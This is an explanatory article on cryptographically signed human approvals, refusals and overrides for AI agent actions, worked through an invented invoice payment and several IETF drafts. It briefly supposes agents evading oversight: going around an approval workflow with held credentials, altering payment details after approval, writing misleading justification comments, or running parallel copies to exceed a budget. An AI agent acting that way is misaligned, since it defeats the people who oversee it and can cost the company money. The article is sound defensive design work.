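# Digitally signed human approvals and overrides in AI agent workflows

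## Approvals, overrides and digital signatures: the basics

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling other systems, such as a payment service or a database. Some organisations let agents do routine work alone but make them wait before a consequential step until a named person approves, refuses or changes it. A digitally signed approval is a record of that person's decision, signed with their cryptographic key so that others can check the record later.

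Software that acts without human supervision is older than language models. The U.S. Code has defined an "electronic agent" since 2000 as a program that initiates actions or responds to records "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual". Such software now makes more decisions and has access to more systems. The CHEQ draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards, describes AI agents as applications built on large language models that typically operate on behalf of a person or organisation. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, adds that these systems increasingly hold credentials that let them take irreversible actions, such as releasing payments or deleting data. Schrock's document is also an IETF draft, not an agreed standard, and Schrock works for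 EMILIA Protocol, Inc., the company whose protocol it specifies.

### An invoice, step by step

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent for accounts payable. The agent reads supplier invoices and prepares the payments. For invoice 7731, it proposes to pay 48,200 US dollars to a supplier account ending in 4417. A company rule holds any payment of that size for approval, so the approval software sends the details to the controller, the senior accountant responsible for the company's books. She has 15 minutes to decide. If she approves, the payment service sends the money. If she refuses or the 15 minutes run out, the payment is not made.

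The payment as the agent put it forward is the *proposed action*, a single operation with all its details fixed, here the amount and the recipient. The controller is the *reviewer*, the person with authority to approve, refuse, change or stop the action. Her *approval* is a decision to let that one action go ahead. The payment service is the *executing system* because it carries out the action.

The payment is held even though the company has already given the agent permission to pay suppliers, because ordinary access control determines who may use a system and for what kinds of action, but not whether a particular payment is a good idea. Schrock's example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as the supplier and asks the company to use new bank details. Suppose the agent got the account ending in 4417 from such an email. The agent has logged in properly and is allowed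 to pay suppliers, so every check on the login session passes and the thief gets 48,200 dollars. To have a chance of catching the fraud, a person or program has to examine this specific payment and the account it is going to.

All the details need to be fixed because an agent may change them after approval. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping address. The scan still identifies the employee, who hasn't approved the new quantity or address. Tsipursky argues that a material change should cancel the approval and require the agent to ask again, and that an approval should expire after a stated time even if nothing changes.

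Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* describes a plan to let applications require a biometric check from an authorised employee before an agent performs a privileged operation. The article cautions that verifying a person's identity does not establish authorisation for a particular action, so the application still has to connect the two. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, likewise wants biometric checks to link a deliberate approval to a specific action as well as show that a human is present. At least one company, Tempo, says it has built this. By its own account, it asks staff for a fingerprint tap on a laptop before high-impact operations, and the system ties each tap to the particular code change, deployment or request. Tempo says it wanted a physical act because malware on the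 laptop could otherwise approve operations using the credentials stored there.

### Overrides

An *override* is any decision by the controller that differs from what the agent or the automatic rules would have done. Refusing invoice 7731 is an override. So is cutting the amount to 42,800 dollars because part of the order never arrived, although this creates a different proposed action from the one the agent sent. She might also stop a payment under way or reverse one that has gone through.

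An override can also allow an action that a rule has blocked. Suppose another rule blocks the invoice as a suspected duplicate, but the controller knows that the supplier delivered twice and lets the invoice through. An auditor would probably want to see that decision at least as much as a refusal, because it bypasses a safeguard.

### Before, during and after

People use "human oversight" for quite different arrangements, which differ in timing. An approval comes before the action, such as before the agent sends a payment. Monitoring happens during the action. For example, a person or another program watches the agent pay a batch of eighty invoices and can halt the run at number thirty. Oracle's plans also include independent monitors that can detect and stop activity outside approved boundaries, according to Biometric Update. Review comes afterwards, when an internal auditor asks about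 each payment in a sample from last month.

Of these, only approval makes the action wait for a person. Monitoring limits the damage if the person watching reacts quickly, but a single bank transfer may leave very little time to do so. Review can reveal the mistake afterwards and perhaps help recover the money.

But each approval takes some of the reviewer's attention. Cloud provider AWS's guidance for people who build agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that sending every action to a human leads to rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent with no bounds. AWS recommends pausing only high-risk operations, giving the reviewer enough context and a defined time window, and logging who decided and when. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists payments, deletions and external communications as operations that need oversight.

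It also matters which system pauses the action. Cloudflare describes several places to pause, including a long-running workflow that waits for an answer and a check just before model-written code calls a tool. Both are on the agent's side. If only the company's workflow software is holding invoice 7731, an agent that has the bank credentials and finds a way around the workflow can pay it without asking anyone. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), the executing service responds to a request with a challenge. The agent's software must take that challenge to an authorisation server, which obtains whatever human approval the operation needs. Schrock also considers a check by the executing system the strongest arrangement, and ranks setups that check only in intermediate software as weaker.

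### Hashes, keys and signatures

To check that the controller approved this payment, the payment service needs something from her that matches only these details. A digital signature provides this, and it has two ingredients.

One is a hash function, which takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, the function in Schrock's draft, returns 256 bits whether the input is one invoice or the whole ledger. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which US federal agencies follow, relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs that give the same digest. The digest therefore works as a fingerprint of the data, and in practice changing one digit of the amount changes the digest.

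Signing also requires a key pair, which is two mathematically related values. The controller keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Her device combines the private key with the digest to make the signature. Anyone who has the public key, the payment details and the signature can check whether the three match, but can't use the public key to make a new signature.

A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods that the NIST standard approves, shows how this works with small numbers. The "digest" here is the remainder when the amount plus the last four digits of the account is divided by 33. For invoice 7731, the sum is 48,200 + 4,417 = 52,617, so the digest is 15. The controller's private key is 7. She raises 15 to the seventh power and divides by 33, and the remainder, 27, is her signature. The public key is 3, together with the 33, which is also public. The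 payment service raises 27 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 15. It also works out the digest of the payment order it received, gets 15 again, and accepts.

Now somebody changes the amount to 84,200 dollars after she has signed. The payment service adds 4,417, gets 88,617, and finds a remainder of 12. The signature still gives 15, so the service rejects the order. The mismatch shows that the order differs from the one the controller signed, but not which detail changed or who changed it.

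The toy example is also easy to break. Adding exactly 33 dollars to the amount gives a digest of 15 again, so the old signature passes. Anyone can also find the private key by trying small numbers until one works. In real systems, a 256-bit digest has about 10^77 possible values, and RSA uses a number hundreds of digits long in place of 33.

The mathematics doesn't identify the key's owner. NIST notes that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Someone the payment service trusts therefore has to vouch that the public key belongs to the controller, for instance by issuing a certificate. If the company's IT department generates the controller's key pair and keeps a copy, the department can sign as her. Schrock's draft therefore requires that the firm running the approval system never has the reviewer's private key.

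### A click, an electronic signature and a digital signature

When a software vendor says that a manager "signed off" on an agent's action, the phrase could mean any of three things.

An approval may mean that the controller clicks "Approve" in a workflow tool, and the tool records her user name and the time in its database.

A "digitally signed" approval may mean one with an electronic signature, which is a very broad legal category. The U.S. Code definition covers any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that goes with a record and that a person adopts intending to sign it. The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 has a similar basic definition, covering data that goes with other data and that the signatory uses to sign, but it adds stricter "advanced" and "qualified" levels. The basic definitions don't mention keys or hashes. A name typed at the end of an email or a click on "I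 agree" can be enough.

Or it may mean a digital signature, the result of the calculation above.

Electronic and digital signatures are often confused because they overlap. The controller's click can be an electronic signature if she meant to sign by it, and it may bind her company completely, yet it gives the bank nothing to verify. A digital signature can also be made without any intent to sign. Many people now log in with a passkey, a private key that is stored in a phone, computer or security key and works after a touch, a PIN or a biometric check. Each login produces a valid digital signature, but nobody who logs in this way thinks they have agreed to a payment. A useful approval record has to show both that the person meant to sign, which is what matters legally, and that the key and the data fit together, which is all the calculation shows.

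### Trusting the party under examination

Suppose that a year later the real supplier complains that nobody paid invoice 7731 and that the account ending in 4417 was never theirs. The company's insurer asks who approved the payment. The company shows the insurer a row in its workflow tool that lists invoice 7731 as approved, with the controller's name and a time. The controller says she never saw the invoice.

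The insurer is stuck because whoever administers the database could have added that row yesterday or changed the account number in it. Schrock writes that human approval, where it exists, is typically a click that a workflow tool records in a database which the operator of the approval system controls and can alter. The draft's introduction gives no figures for "typically". In the July 2026 version, Schrock wrote that auditors, business partners and regulators have to trust logs "produced by the party whose conduct is under examination".

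A database log still has value, because most operators are honest and an auditor can compare the row with bank statements, backups and emails. But the log is weakest when it matters most, when the operator has something to hide or an intruder has had free access to its systems. If the controller had signed the payment details with a key that only she held, the company could still lose the record or refuse to produce it, but it couldn't forge one in her name.

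A signature, however, shifts some of the trust required to whoever vouched that the key was hers and to the device that showed her the payment. Schrock's claims about this have become more modest. In the July version, Schrock promised a receipt that outsiders could verify offline "forever", as proof that a named human had approved the action. By mid-August, the draft referred to an enrolled key and said that the link from key to person rests on the word of whoever keeps the directory of keys. The draft also stated that checking a receipt offline does not establish that the signer understood the action or that anyone carried it out.

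An insurer with a signed record for invoice 7731 would still have to ask exactly what the controller signed, whether she reviewed the payment or just tapped the screen, and who besides the company can check the record now.

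## What a signed approval contains

In the toy example, the controller's signature covered an amount and four digits of an account number. The insurer also needs to know which company rule applied, which payment service the approval was for, and whether anyone used the approval twice. The EMILIA Protocol (EP), the format in Schrock's draft, has fields for all of this and is specific enough to work through with invoice 7731.

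The IETF has not endorsed EP. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and in August 2026 the IETF listed Schrock's document as an individual submission, with no area director (an IETF official who takes drafts through approval) responsible for it. The "Standards Track" label on its cover is only the status Schrock intends for it. The format is still changing. Revision 12, dated 16 August, came a week after revision 11 and expires in February 2027. Until revision 11 the record had no field for the payment service, although Schrock had promised one in the summary of revision 10.

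### The payment as data

The approval software first writes the payment down as an *Action Object* in JSON, a text format made of names and values. For invoice 7731 it could look like this:

```
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "payment.release",
  "target": { "system": "payments.example",
              "resource": "invoice/7731" },
  "parameters": { "amount": "48200.00", "currency": "USD",
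                  "beneficiary_account_hash": "sha256:..." },
  "initiator": "ep:entity:payables-agent",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:payments-over-25k@v3",
  "requested_at": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z"
}
```

The initiator is the agent, and the policy is the third version of the company's rule for payments over 25,000 dollars. A digest replaces the supplier's account number because approval records go to auditors and insurers who may not need to know the number. A plain digest wouldn't hide much, since account numbers are short enough for someone to try every possibility. EP therefore allows a *salted* hash, which mixes random data into the number first. The payment service must be able to recompute the hash. The controller can't recognise an account from a digest, so her app presumably also needs the number and the salt to show her "4417".

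Two programs can write the same payment differently. One may put the currency before the amount, or add a space after a comma. A person would hardly notice, but SHA-256 would return an unrelated digest and the payment service would reject a genuine approval. EP therefore has every program put the record into a *canonical form*, one fixed way of writing the data, before computing the digest. It uses an existing set of rules called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the field names and removes optional spaces. Both programs then get the same text for the amount and currency:

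```
{"amount":"48200.00","currency":"USD"}
```

These rules only tidy the text, so the company must still choose one format for amounts. "48200.00" and "48200.0" are the same sum of money but different strings, with different digests.

Some records are too ambiguous to standardize. Suppose an order has two fields called "amount", the first containing 48,200 and the second 84,200. Some JSON readers keep the first and others keep the last, so one part of the payment service might check the digest of a $48,200 payment while another sends $84,200. Schrock requires every verifier to reject duplicate names. Verifiers must also reject numbers that aren't whole, which is a good reason to write the amount as text.

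The *action hash* is the SHA-256 hash of the canonical text. The payment service has to compute it from the payment details it receives. If it accepted a hash supplied by the agent, the agent could send the hash of one payment with the details of another.

### The conditions of the approval

The controller doesn't sign the action hash by itself. The software puts it into a second record, the *Authorization Context*, together with the conditions under which her approval counts. These are the main fields, with the reason each might make the payment service refuse:

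| Field | Value for invoice 7731 | The payment service refuses if |
|---|---|---|
| `action_hash` | Digest of the Action Object | the order has a different digest |
| `policy_hash` | Digest of the payment rule | the rule now in force has a different digest |
| `audience` | Address of the payment service | the address is not its own |
| `approver` | The controller's identifier | current policy doesn't assign her to this payment |
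| `authorization_instance` | Random number for this request | the number is unknown or already used |
| `nonce` | Random number for her copy of the request | another approver's copy has the same number |
| `issued_at`, `expires_at` | 14:00:00 and 14:15:00 | its clock is outside these times |

The policy field contains a digest because names are easy to reuse. Suppose the controller signs at 14:04, and at 14:05 someone edits the rule to require two approvers but forgets to change its version number. The name on her approval still matches but the digest doesn't, so the payment service refuses, and the company has to ask again under the new rule. A year later, the insurer can use the digest to confirm which text applied, as long as somebody kept a copy of the old one.

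The expiry time applies to the payment service as well as the controller. If the controller signs at 14:14:50 but the payment service receives the order at 14:15:02, the approval has already expired.

The one-time number for the request prevents a second payment on the same approval. It has at least 128 random bits, too many for anyone to guess. The payment service, or another component it trusts, issues and stores the number, and the approval software may not choose it. The service accepts the payment and marks the number as used in one indivisible step, so two copies of the order that arrive together can't both pass. This protection covers only systems that share the list of used numbers. Schrock concedes that the record alone can't rule out that an unconnected system also acted on the same approval.

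The agent can also give its reason for asking, using an optional field that holds one of six codes, such as "magnitude" for a sum too large for the agent to handle alone or "novelty" for a supplier it has never paid. It may add a comment of up to 280 characters. The controller's signature covers the comment, so an auditor can see later what the agent told her. But an agent controlled by a fraudster's email could use the comment to mislead her, for example by writing "Supplier confirmed new account by phone". Schrock therefore has the app show the comment as plain text, label it as the agent's unverified claim and keep it apart from the payment details. The company's rules may never let a good reason from the agent reduce the number of approvals required.

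### Signing with a passkey

The software next computes a digest of the whole context, and the controller's device signs that digest. If she uses a passkey, the device signs through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes how it works. A website sends the device a *challenge*, which in an ordinary login is a random number. The device signs some data of its own together with a hash of the *client data*, which contains the challenge and the website's address. EP keeps this procedure but replaces the random number with the digest of the context. The payment service can tell the controller's approval from one of her logins because the signature from a login covers a challenge that matches no payment.

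If someone changes the account number after the approver has signed, the Action Object's digest changes. The context includes that digest as a field, so the context's own digest also changes and no longer matches the challenge the approver's device signed.

The device's own data includes flags that record what the person did. *User presence* means that somebody responded, typically by touching the device. *User verification* means that the device also checked a biometric or a PIN. EP requires user verification, so a colleague who finds the controller's security key in her desk drawer can't approve invoice 7731 with a touch alone. If she has told him her PIN, he can approve it, and the flag will be the same. A passkey also doesn't display the challenge it signs, so she relies on the requesting page or app to show her what she is approving.

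Kodathala and colleagues built their system, ASU, on the same principle. A gateway on a separate machine stores the agent's exact request, the user's phone signs a challenge that commits to the request's digest, and the gateway carries out only the stored version. Unlike in EP, the description that the gateway hashes never includes the agent's explanation. They acknowledge that the principle already appears in a Microsoft design, in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, and in European payment rules, which tie the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee.

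A survey by Wang and colleagues, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval in some form. But Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and concluded from their reading of the programming interfaces that none produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### What the payment service receives

Before the payment, the company sends the payment service a single file, which Schrock calls an *Authorization Bundle*. It contains the Action Object, the context and the controller's signature. If the service requires them, the file also includes proof that her key is in the company's directory of approvers and evidence of what her screen showed. If she refuses to approve the payment, she signs that decision too.

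The service's check has three possible results. SATISFIED means the evidence is in order. REFUSE means the service found a definite fault, such as a wrong digest or an expired approval. INDETERMINATE means it couldn't finish the check, perhaps because it couldn't reach the list of revoked keys. Schrock forbids treating INDETERMINATE as a pass, even if a network fault then holds up the day's payments. Otherwise, a thief who could cut the connection to the list could use a key that the company had already cancelled.

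Schrock insists that the record is "evidence, not authorization", so even when the result is SATISFIED, the authorisation server still decides whether to pay. The controller may have properly approved invoice 7731 while the company's account is short of money or frozen by a court. The file has no field for the outcome, because nothing has happened yet. Once the service accepts the approval, the software creates a second record, the *Trust Receipt*, which also records the approval's use and includes proof that the receipt is in a log.

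### Who holds the key

All of this depends on the controller being the only person who can use her private key. EP sorts keys by who holds them and labels every signature A, B or C to show which kind of key was used.

An A key, the class Schrock recommends, is a passkey that the controller's own device generates and keeps. When the controller enrols the key, the company should also collect the device's *attestation*, which is evidence that the key is in hardware and not in a file that somebody could copy.

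A B key is kept in software the approver controls, such as a mobile app or her computer's key store. Schrock accepts this where a passkey is impractical, for example on a terminal with no browser. The firm that runs the approval system still can't sign for her, but malware on her computer might be able to copy or use the key.

With a C key, that firm signs on her behalf after she logs in. The digital signature is valid, and the invoice would look just as well protected in a sales demonstration. But the firm can produce such a signature at any time, even if she has not seen the invoice. Schrock includes this class only to describe older systems, and advises anyone who relies on such a record to treat it as the firm's own assertion.

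A key reliably identifies a person only if the right party controls the directory that connects keys to people. The firm running the approval system could generate a new key, list it under the controller's name and sign with it, even if it can't forge her existing signature. Schrock therefore wants the company, not the firm, to sign the directory. If the company has given the firm control of the directory, a company administrator or a group of existing approvers must countersign every new entry. If only the firm's key has signed the directory, verifiers must treat every approval as the firm's own claim, even one signed with a passkey. Schrock admits that EP's reference software doesn't do this yet.

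This arrangement suits a company that distrusts its software supplier, but it is less useful to the insurer, who distrusts the company. If the company runs the approval system itself, its directory key is also the operator's key. On a strict reading of Schrock's rule, the insurer should then give the controller's passkey signature no more weight than the company's own statement, unless someone else has vouched for the entry.

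In some systems the reviewer needs no signing key. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), also an Internet-Draft, describes a format from the Danish company NordenSoft. A *gate*, the software that holds back the agent's action until someone decides, creates the approval record and signs it with its own key. The controller's name is only a field in the record. According to Toraman, the signature shows that the gate issued the record and that the record hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show that the controller held any key or who physically approved. In a related draft on NOA receipts, Toraman states that a receipt does not claim "that a named approver authorized this exact action before it ran".

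Such a record is better for the insurer than the row in the workflow tool, because an intruder who gets into the database without the gate's key can't rewrite the account number unnoticed. But if the controller says she never saw invoice 7731, the signature doesn't show that she did, because it is the gate's signature and the company runs the gate. The key also needs better protection than it has so far. Toraman acknowledges that NOA's reference software keeps the key that signs permissions to execute inside the same process those permissions are supposed to protect.

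Unlike EP's digest, NOA's is meant to link a payment to its approval. It combines ten values, including the hash of the approval record and a random number for the payment attempt, into a reference that the company can attach to the payment. An auditor can then match a line in the bank's records to an approval. Nobody signs this digest, and a match alone does not show that the approval is genuine. Toraman describes a test in which a forged approval record and a permission whose "signature" was 64 zero bytes passed the digest calculation, and only the separate signature check rejected them.

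### Several approvers

Companies often want more than one person to approve a large payment. Suppose invoice 7731 needs approval from any two of the controller, the treasurer and the chief financial officer. In Schrock's format, each of them gets a separate context. All three contexts have the same action hash and request number, but each has a different approver and nonce. Two valid signatures are enough, but the payment service must refuse the payment if there is only one.

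The shared request number prevents approvals of separate requests from being combined. Suppose an agent asks for approval of a payment at 14:00. The controller signs, but the treasurer wants to see the delivery note first. At 14:10 the software sends the same payment out for approval again. By now the controller has doubts and refuses, while the treasurer has seen the note and signs. At 14:12 the company has two genuine, unexpired signatures on the same payment, but the controller and treasurer never approved the same request. Because the signatures have different request numbers, the payment service does not combine them. Schrock requires anyone who implements the format to test this case.

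The payment service must also get the list of eligible approvers from current policy or the authorisation server. If it accepted the list in the file, an attacker could list two colluding employees whose signatures were valid but who had no authority over supplier payments.

The agent may not approve its own proposal, and one person may not sign twice. This is separation of duties. The software can apply it only to the identities in the directory, so the signatures will pass if one person controls two of those identities or if two people conspire.

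A malicious approval system might also give the controller one reason for the payment and the treasurer another, and both would sign the same amount and account. Schrock requires the agent's stated reason to be identical in every context. Older verifiers don't check for differences, and newer ones must report them, but the signatures remain valid either way.

The controller may pass her authority to a deputy, for example to cover a holiday. The deputy is then bound by the controller's own limits or those in the delegation, whichever are narrower. If she may approve payments up to 50,000 dollars and the delegation form allows 100,000, the deputy's limit is 50,000. Schrock recommends at most two such steps, each with its own signature. As with the directory rule, EP's reference software doesn't yet enforce this.

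### Standing mandates

In the example so far, the controller looks at invoice 7731 before the agent pays it. A company with thousands of small invoices can't review every one this way. Someone at the company can instead sign a *standing mandate*, which permits a class of actions in advance, within stated limits.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such a mandate could contain. The mandate identifies the person or organisation giving permission and the agent receiving it, and includes a validity period, conditions such as permitted hours, and the giver's signature. Its core is a list of *grants*. Each grant covers one tool, such as the bank's payment function, and limits the values the agent may pass to it. The grant also specifies whether a matching action goes ahead automatically, waits for a person to confirm it or is forbidden, and it may include a quota.

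A mandate for the accounts-payable agent might have these grants:

- Pay suppliers on an approved list of accounts up to 5,000 dollars each, automatically, to a total of 60,000 dollars a month.
- Pay accounts on the same list from 5,000 to 100,000 dollars, after a person confirms.
- Change a supplier's bank details: forbidden.

A proxy between the agent and its tools checks each request against the mandate using fixed rules, without an AI model. If the account ending in 4417 is on the approved list, invoice 7731 fits the second grant and goes to the controller, whose screen shows the payment beside the clause that sent it to her. If the account isn't on the list, no grant fits and the proxy rejects the request immediately. The mandate could therefore stop the email fraud without relying on the controller to spot it, unless someone has already persuaded the company to add the thief's account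 to the list.

Writing a mandate takes some care. Once the agent has used up the 60,000 dollars, for instance, the proxy refuses even a 300-dollar bill unless another grant requires passing it to a person. By Racioppi's formula, an action that fits any automatic grant goes ahead, even if it also fits a "forbidden" grant. If an author permits all payments under 5,000 dollars and separately forbids payments to one supplier, payments under 5,000 dollars to that supplier still go through.

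An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent if the mandate allows it, but only by narrowing it. The second agent can't get a larger limit, and an action that needed confirmation can't become automatic. Racioppi says Mandato is still under construction. The paper describes how to measure its speed and reliability but reports no measurements.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the user signs the scope and time window before the agent starts. The user also signs a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent and a commitment to the state of the model. The hash and the commitment would help in a dispute over whether the agent that made the payment was the one the user had agreed to.

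Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that a signed token can't enforce a budget shared between copies of an agent. If two copies run at once with 10,000 dollars left in the budget, both can check the balance before either pays, and each can then pay 8,000. Each payment is within the signed limit, but together they exceed it by 6,000. The paper proposes reserving the money in a common record before each payment and settling the entry afterwards. The first copy would then reserve 8,000, and the second would find only 2,000 left.

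The company can truthfully tell the insurer that an authorised person digitally signed for the payment, whether the signature is on a fresh approval or a mandate. For a fresh approval, the controller had invoice 7731 in front of her and 15 minutes to decide, whereas a mandate may have been signed eight months earlier by someone who never heard of the invoice. The insurer would ask the controller what she checked. It would ask the mandate's signer why the limits were so high, and then test for itself whether the payment fell within them.

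The record therefore has to show which kind of permission applied. Mandato's log does part of this. Each entry identifies the exact mandate and version, and records the result and the outcome of each limit check. If someone has signed a waiver of the human check, the entry can be traced to that signature, which Racioppi considers one of the main benefits. The log is weaker in the middle case, where the mandate sends a payment to a person for confirmation, because a log entry as Racioppi defines it has no field for that person's signature. The insurer would have a signed rule requiring someone to confirm invoice 7731, but only the operator's log as evidence that the controller did.

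EP can cover that case because its signed context has an optional field for the agent's delegation. The controller's approval of invoice 7731 can include the reference and digest of the mandate the agent was acting under, and the time the mandate was last observed to be valid. Schrock treats this information as a claim that the payment service has to check with the mandate's issuer. An EP approval can also create a standing budget, but the company can't reuse that approval as proof that the controller agreed to each payment made from that budget.

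## How refusals, changes and overrides are recorded

If the controller disagrees with the agent about invoice 7731, an auditor will want to know both what the agent proposed and what happened instead. The controller can refuse the payment, change it and approve the new version, stop a task that is already running, reverse a completed payment, or allow a payment that a rule has blocked.

The record of an override should hold the digest of the agent's original proposal, the digest of whatever replaced it, the reason, the time and the outcome. It should also show the reviewer's authority, meaning her role and the version of the rule that granted it. Some fields will be empty, since a refusal has no replacement. The outcome usually needs its own later record.

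EP covers some of this, and two other formats take different approaches. HARP, the Human Authorization & Review Protocol, is for coding agents. A person reviews the agent's plans, code changes and commands on a phone and signs a decision on each. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes a log of everything an agent does, with an optional `human_override` field for interventions. Sharif works for CyberSecAI. The HARP column below is based on the project's introductory post.

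| Override | Schrock's EP drafts | HARP | Sharif's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Signed denial | Signed denial | Logged, without the reviewer's signature |
| Change, then approve | New approval, no set field for the link | New decision, no link described | Reason and original action |
| Stop a running task | Signed withdrawal of permission | Undefined | Pause or end of session |
| Reverse a completed action | Separate remedy record | Undefined | No dedicated field |
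| Allow a blocked action | Only if the rules provide for it | Undefined | Reason, and optionally the rule |

### Refusing

In July, Schrock called EP's signed refusals "equally non-repudiable", meaning the controller couldn't credibly deny signing one. The August version claims only that the refusals are attributable, tamper-evident and final, and leaves the legal question aside.

Each request ends as COMMITTED, DENIED or EXPIRED, and nothing can reopen it. EXPIRED is separate from DENIED because failing to respond isn't a decision. If the controller spent the 15 minutes in a meeting, nobody should later read the record to mean that she judged the invoice to be wrong.

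The signature on a refusal has to cover the word "denied". In HARP, each decision has a field set to `allow` or `deny`, and the signature covers every field except the signature itself. Schrock's wording is more ambiguous. For a refusal, the controller's device signs the same digest as for an approval, with an envelope marked "denied". If the signature didn't cover the envelope, anyone could remove it and present the refusal as an approval. Schrock presumably means the signature to cover it, but the draft gives an example of a signed approval and none of a signed refusal, so two programmers could easily build it differently.

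Refusals are also easy to lose when there are several approvers. Suppose invoice 7731 needs two of three approvers, and the controller refuses while the treasurer and the chief financial officer sign. Schrock describes refusals as final, so the payment should stop. But the file sent to the payment service needs only two valid signatures, and an unsigned context counts as belonging to an approver who wasn't needed. If the approval system leaves out the refusal, the file looks the same as if the controller had never responded. The service would detect the refusal only if its list of one-time numbers already showed the request as denied. The company's rules should state whether one refusal outweighs two approvals.

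A refusal ends only one request, so the agent can propose the same payment again until somebody approves it. Comparing digests may not reveal the repeated proposals, because EP's Action Object includes the time of the request, which gives each proposal a new digest. An auditor would have to search for the invoice number instead.

In Sharif's log, "denied" means that a policy or authorisation check blocked the action. Sharif suggests nine reason codes, such as a stale timestamp or a match on a sanctions list. None of them means that a person said no, although companies may add their own codes. The software must log a denial before the action would have run, because an entry written afterwards is no evidence that anything blocked the action. The signature on an entry is optional and comes from the agent or from separate recording software, so if the controller disputes a refusal in her name,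 the log contains only the software's account of what she did.

### Changing the amount

At 14:05 the controller notices that invoice 7731 charges twice for the same $5,400 item. The correct total is $42,800. The controller could take a shortcut by correcting the amount in the existing record and signing it.

Overwriting the record with the correction would destroy the evidence that the agent had asked for 48,200, and the record would no longer match its digest. It would later look as if the agent had read the invoice correctly and the controller had agreed, so anyone counting the agent's mistakes would miss this one.

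The company should therefore keep two proposals, A and B, and link them:

| Time | Record | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent's proposal A | 48,200 dollars |
| 14:06 | Controller's signed refusal of A | Digest of A, reason "duplicate line" |
| 14:08 | Agent's proposal B | 42,800 dollars, digest of A |
| 14:10 | Controller's signed approval of B | Digest of B, her authority, new expiry time |
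| 14:11 | Payment service's result | Digest of B, "paid" |

Record B has to point back to record A, because B didn't exist when the software computed A's digest. Adding a pointer from A to B afterwards would change that digest.

EP has a field that connects each approval to the most recent receipt in the log, but that receipt may concern a different supplier. Schrock sets only a minimum for the contents of the Action Object, however, so the company can add its own line to B's parameters:

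```
"replaces": "sha256:<digest of proposal A>"
```

The controller's signature on B then also covers the link. The payment service must receive this line along with the payment details, or it will compute a different digest. Sharif's `human_override` field serves a similar purpose with an entry for the action the agent would have taken without the intervention, but the definition doesn't specify what that entry must contain.

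The controller should refuse A before approving B. Otherwise A stays open until 14:15, and if the treasurer can also approve payments, the supplier might receive both amounts, 91,000 dollars in total.

The agent writes B, even though the controller chose the amount, because separation of duties would require somebody else to sign if she entered the new payment herself. Having the agent resubmit it formally satisfies the rule, but nobody else has checked her figure. That is probably acceptable if she lowered the amount, but if she raised it or changed the account, the company should want a second approver.

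She also has to check all of B. An agent acting on a fraudster's email could correct the amount but also change the account number, when she expects only the amount to have changed. Her app should show every difference between the two proposals.

### Stopping a running task

If the controller halts the batch of eighty invoices after the thirtieth payment, she has to withdraw the permission the software was using as well as tell it to stop. Otherwise, another copy of the agent might continue the payments.

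*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) defines a signed record for withdrawing an approval. The record identifies the approval and its action digest, the person withdrawing it, the time and, optionally, the reason. It includes the digest so that withdrawing one approval doesn't cancel another if a company reuses an identifier. The payment service accepts the record only if it already has the signer's public key on file.

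A statement can withdraw a receipt, a commit or a delegation. By default, it can't withdraw an Authorization Bundle, the file that exists before a payment, but a payment service may add other types in its own configuration. The service needs a current status list to confirm that a permission is still valid, because the absence of a statement doesn't show this.

The controller's withdrawal might arrive at the same moment as payment thirty-one. For one type of multi-stage task, Schrock requires the system to settle the order in an indivisible step. If the withdrawal comes first, the service refuses the payment. If the payment comes first, its record stays unchanged and the withdrawal applies only to later payments. When the system can't establish the order, it may not infer it from clock times or retry the payment.

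The withdrawal record does not include how much of the task was completed, so the company needs a separate record, which might list thirty payments as made, one as uncertain and forty-nine as not started. Sharif's log can at least show that someone paused or ended the session manually. HARP's states run from "created" to "executed", but there is no state for a task that someone stopped partway through.

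### Reversing a completed payment

If nobody notices the duplicate line until the next day, the bank has already sent 48,200 dollars and the request is permanently COMMITTED. *Action Remedy Receipts for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) treats the recovery of the extra 5,400 dollars as a new action with its own digest and authority, and leaves the original record unchanged. Software that follows the draft must record "rollback" as false, because a refund doesn't change the fact that the money left the account.

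The company first opens a case that identifies the original payment and the evidence against it. The case is only a complaint and authorises nothing. Someone with authority to settle it then decides whether to do nothing or seek a remedy, which can't exceed the amount still in dispute. Any refund then goes through the same kinds of checks as any other consequential action. If the supplier must also take back some goods, the return is a separate action and needs its own evidence.

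If the connection fails during the refund, the software marks the result as indeterminate and doesn't retry until it has authenticated evidence of what happened. Otherwise the company might collect the 5,400 dollars twice. Schrock's company has published code for this process, but according to the draft, nobody has built an independent version or put the system into operation.

### Allowing what a rule has blocked

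If a rule has blocked invoice 7731 as a suspected duplicate, the controller's signature alone can't get the payment through in EP. After checking the signatures, the payment service applies its current rules again and refuses the payment if they forbid it, even if the signatures are valid.

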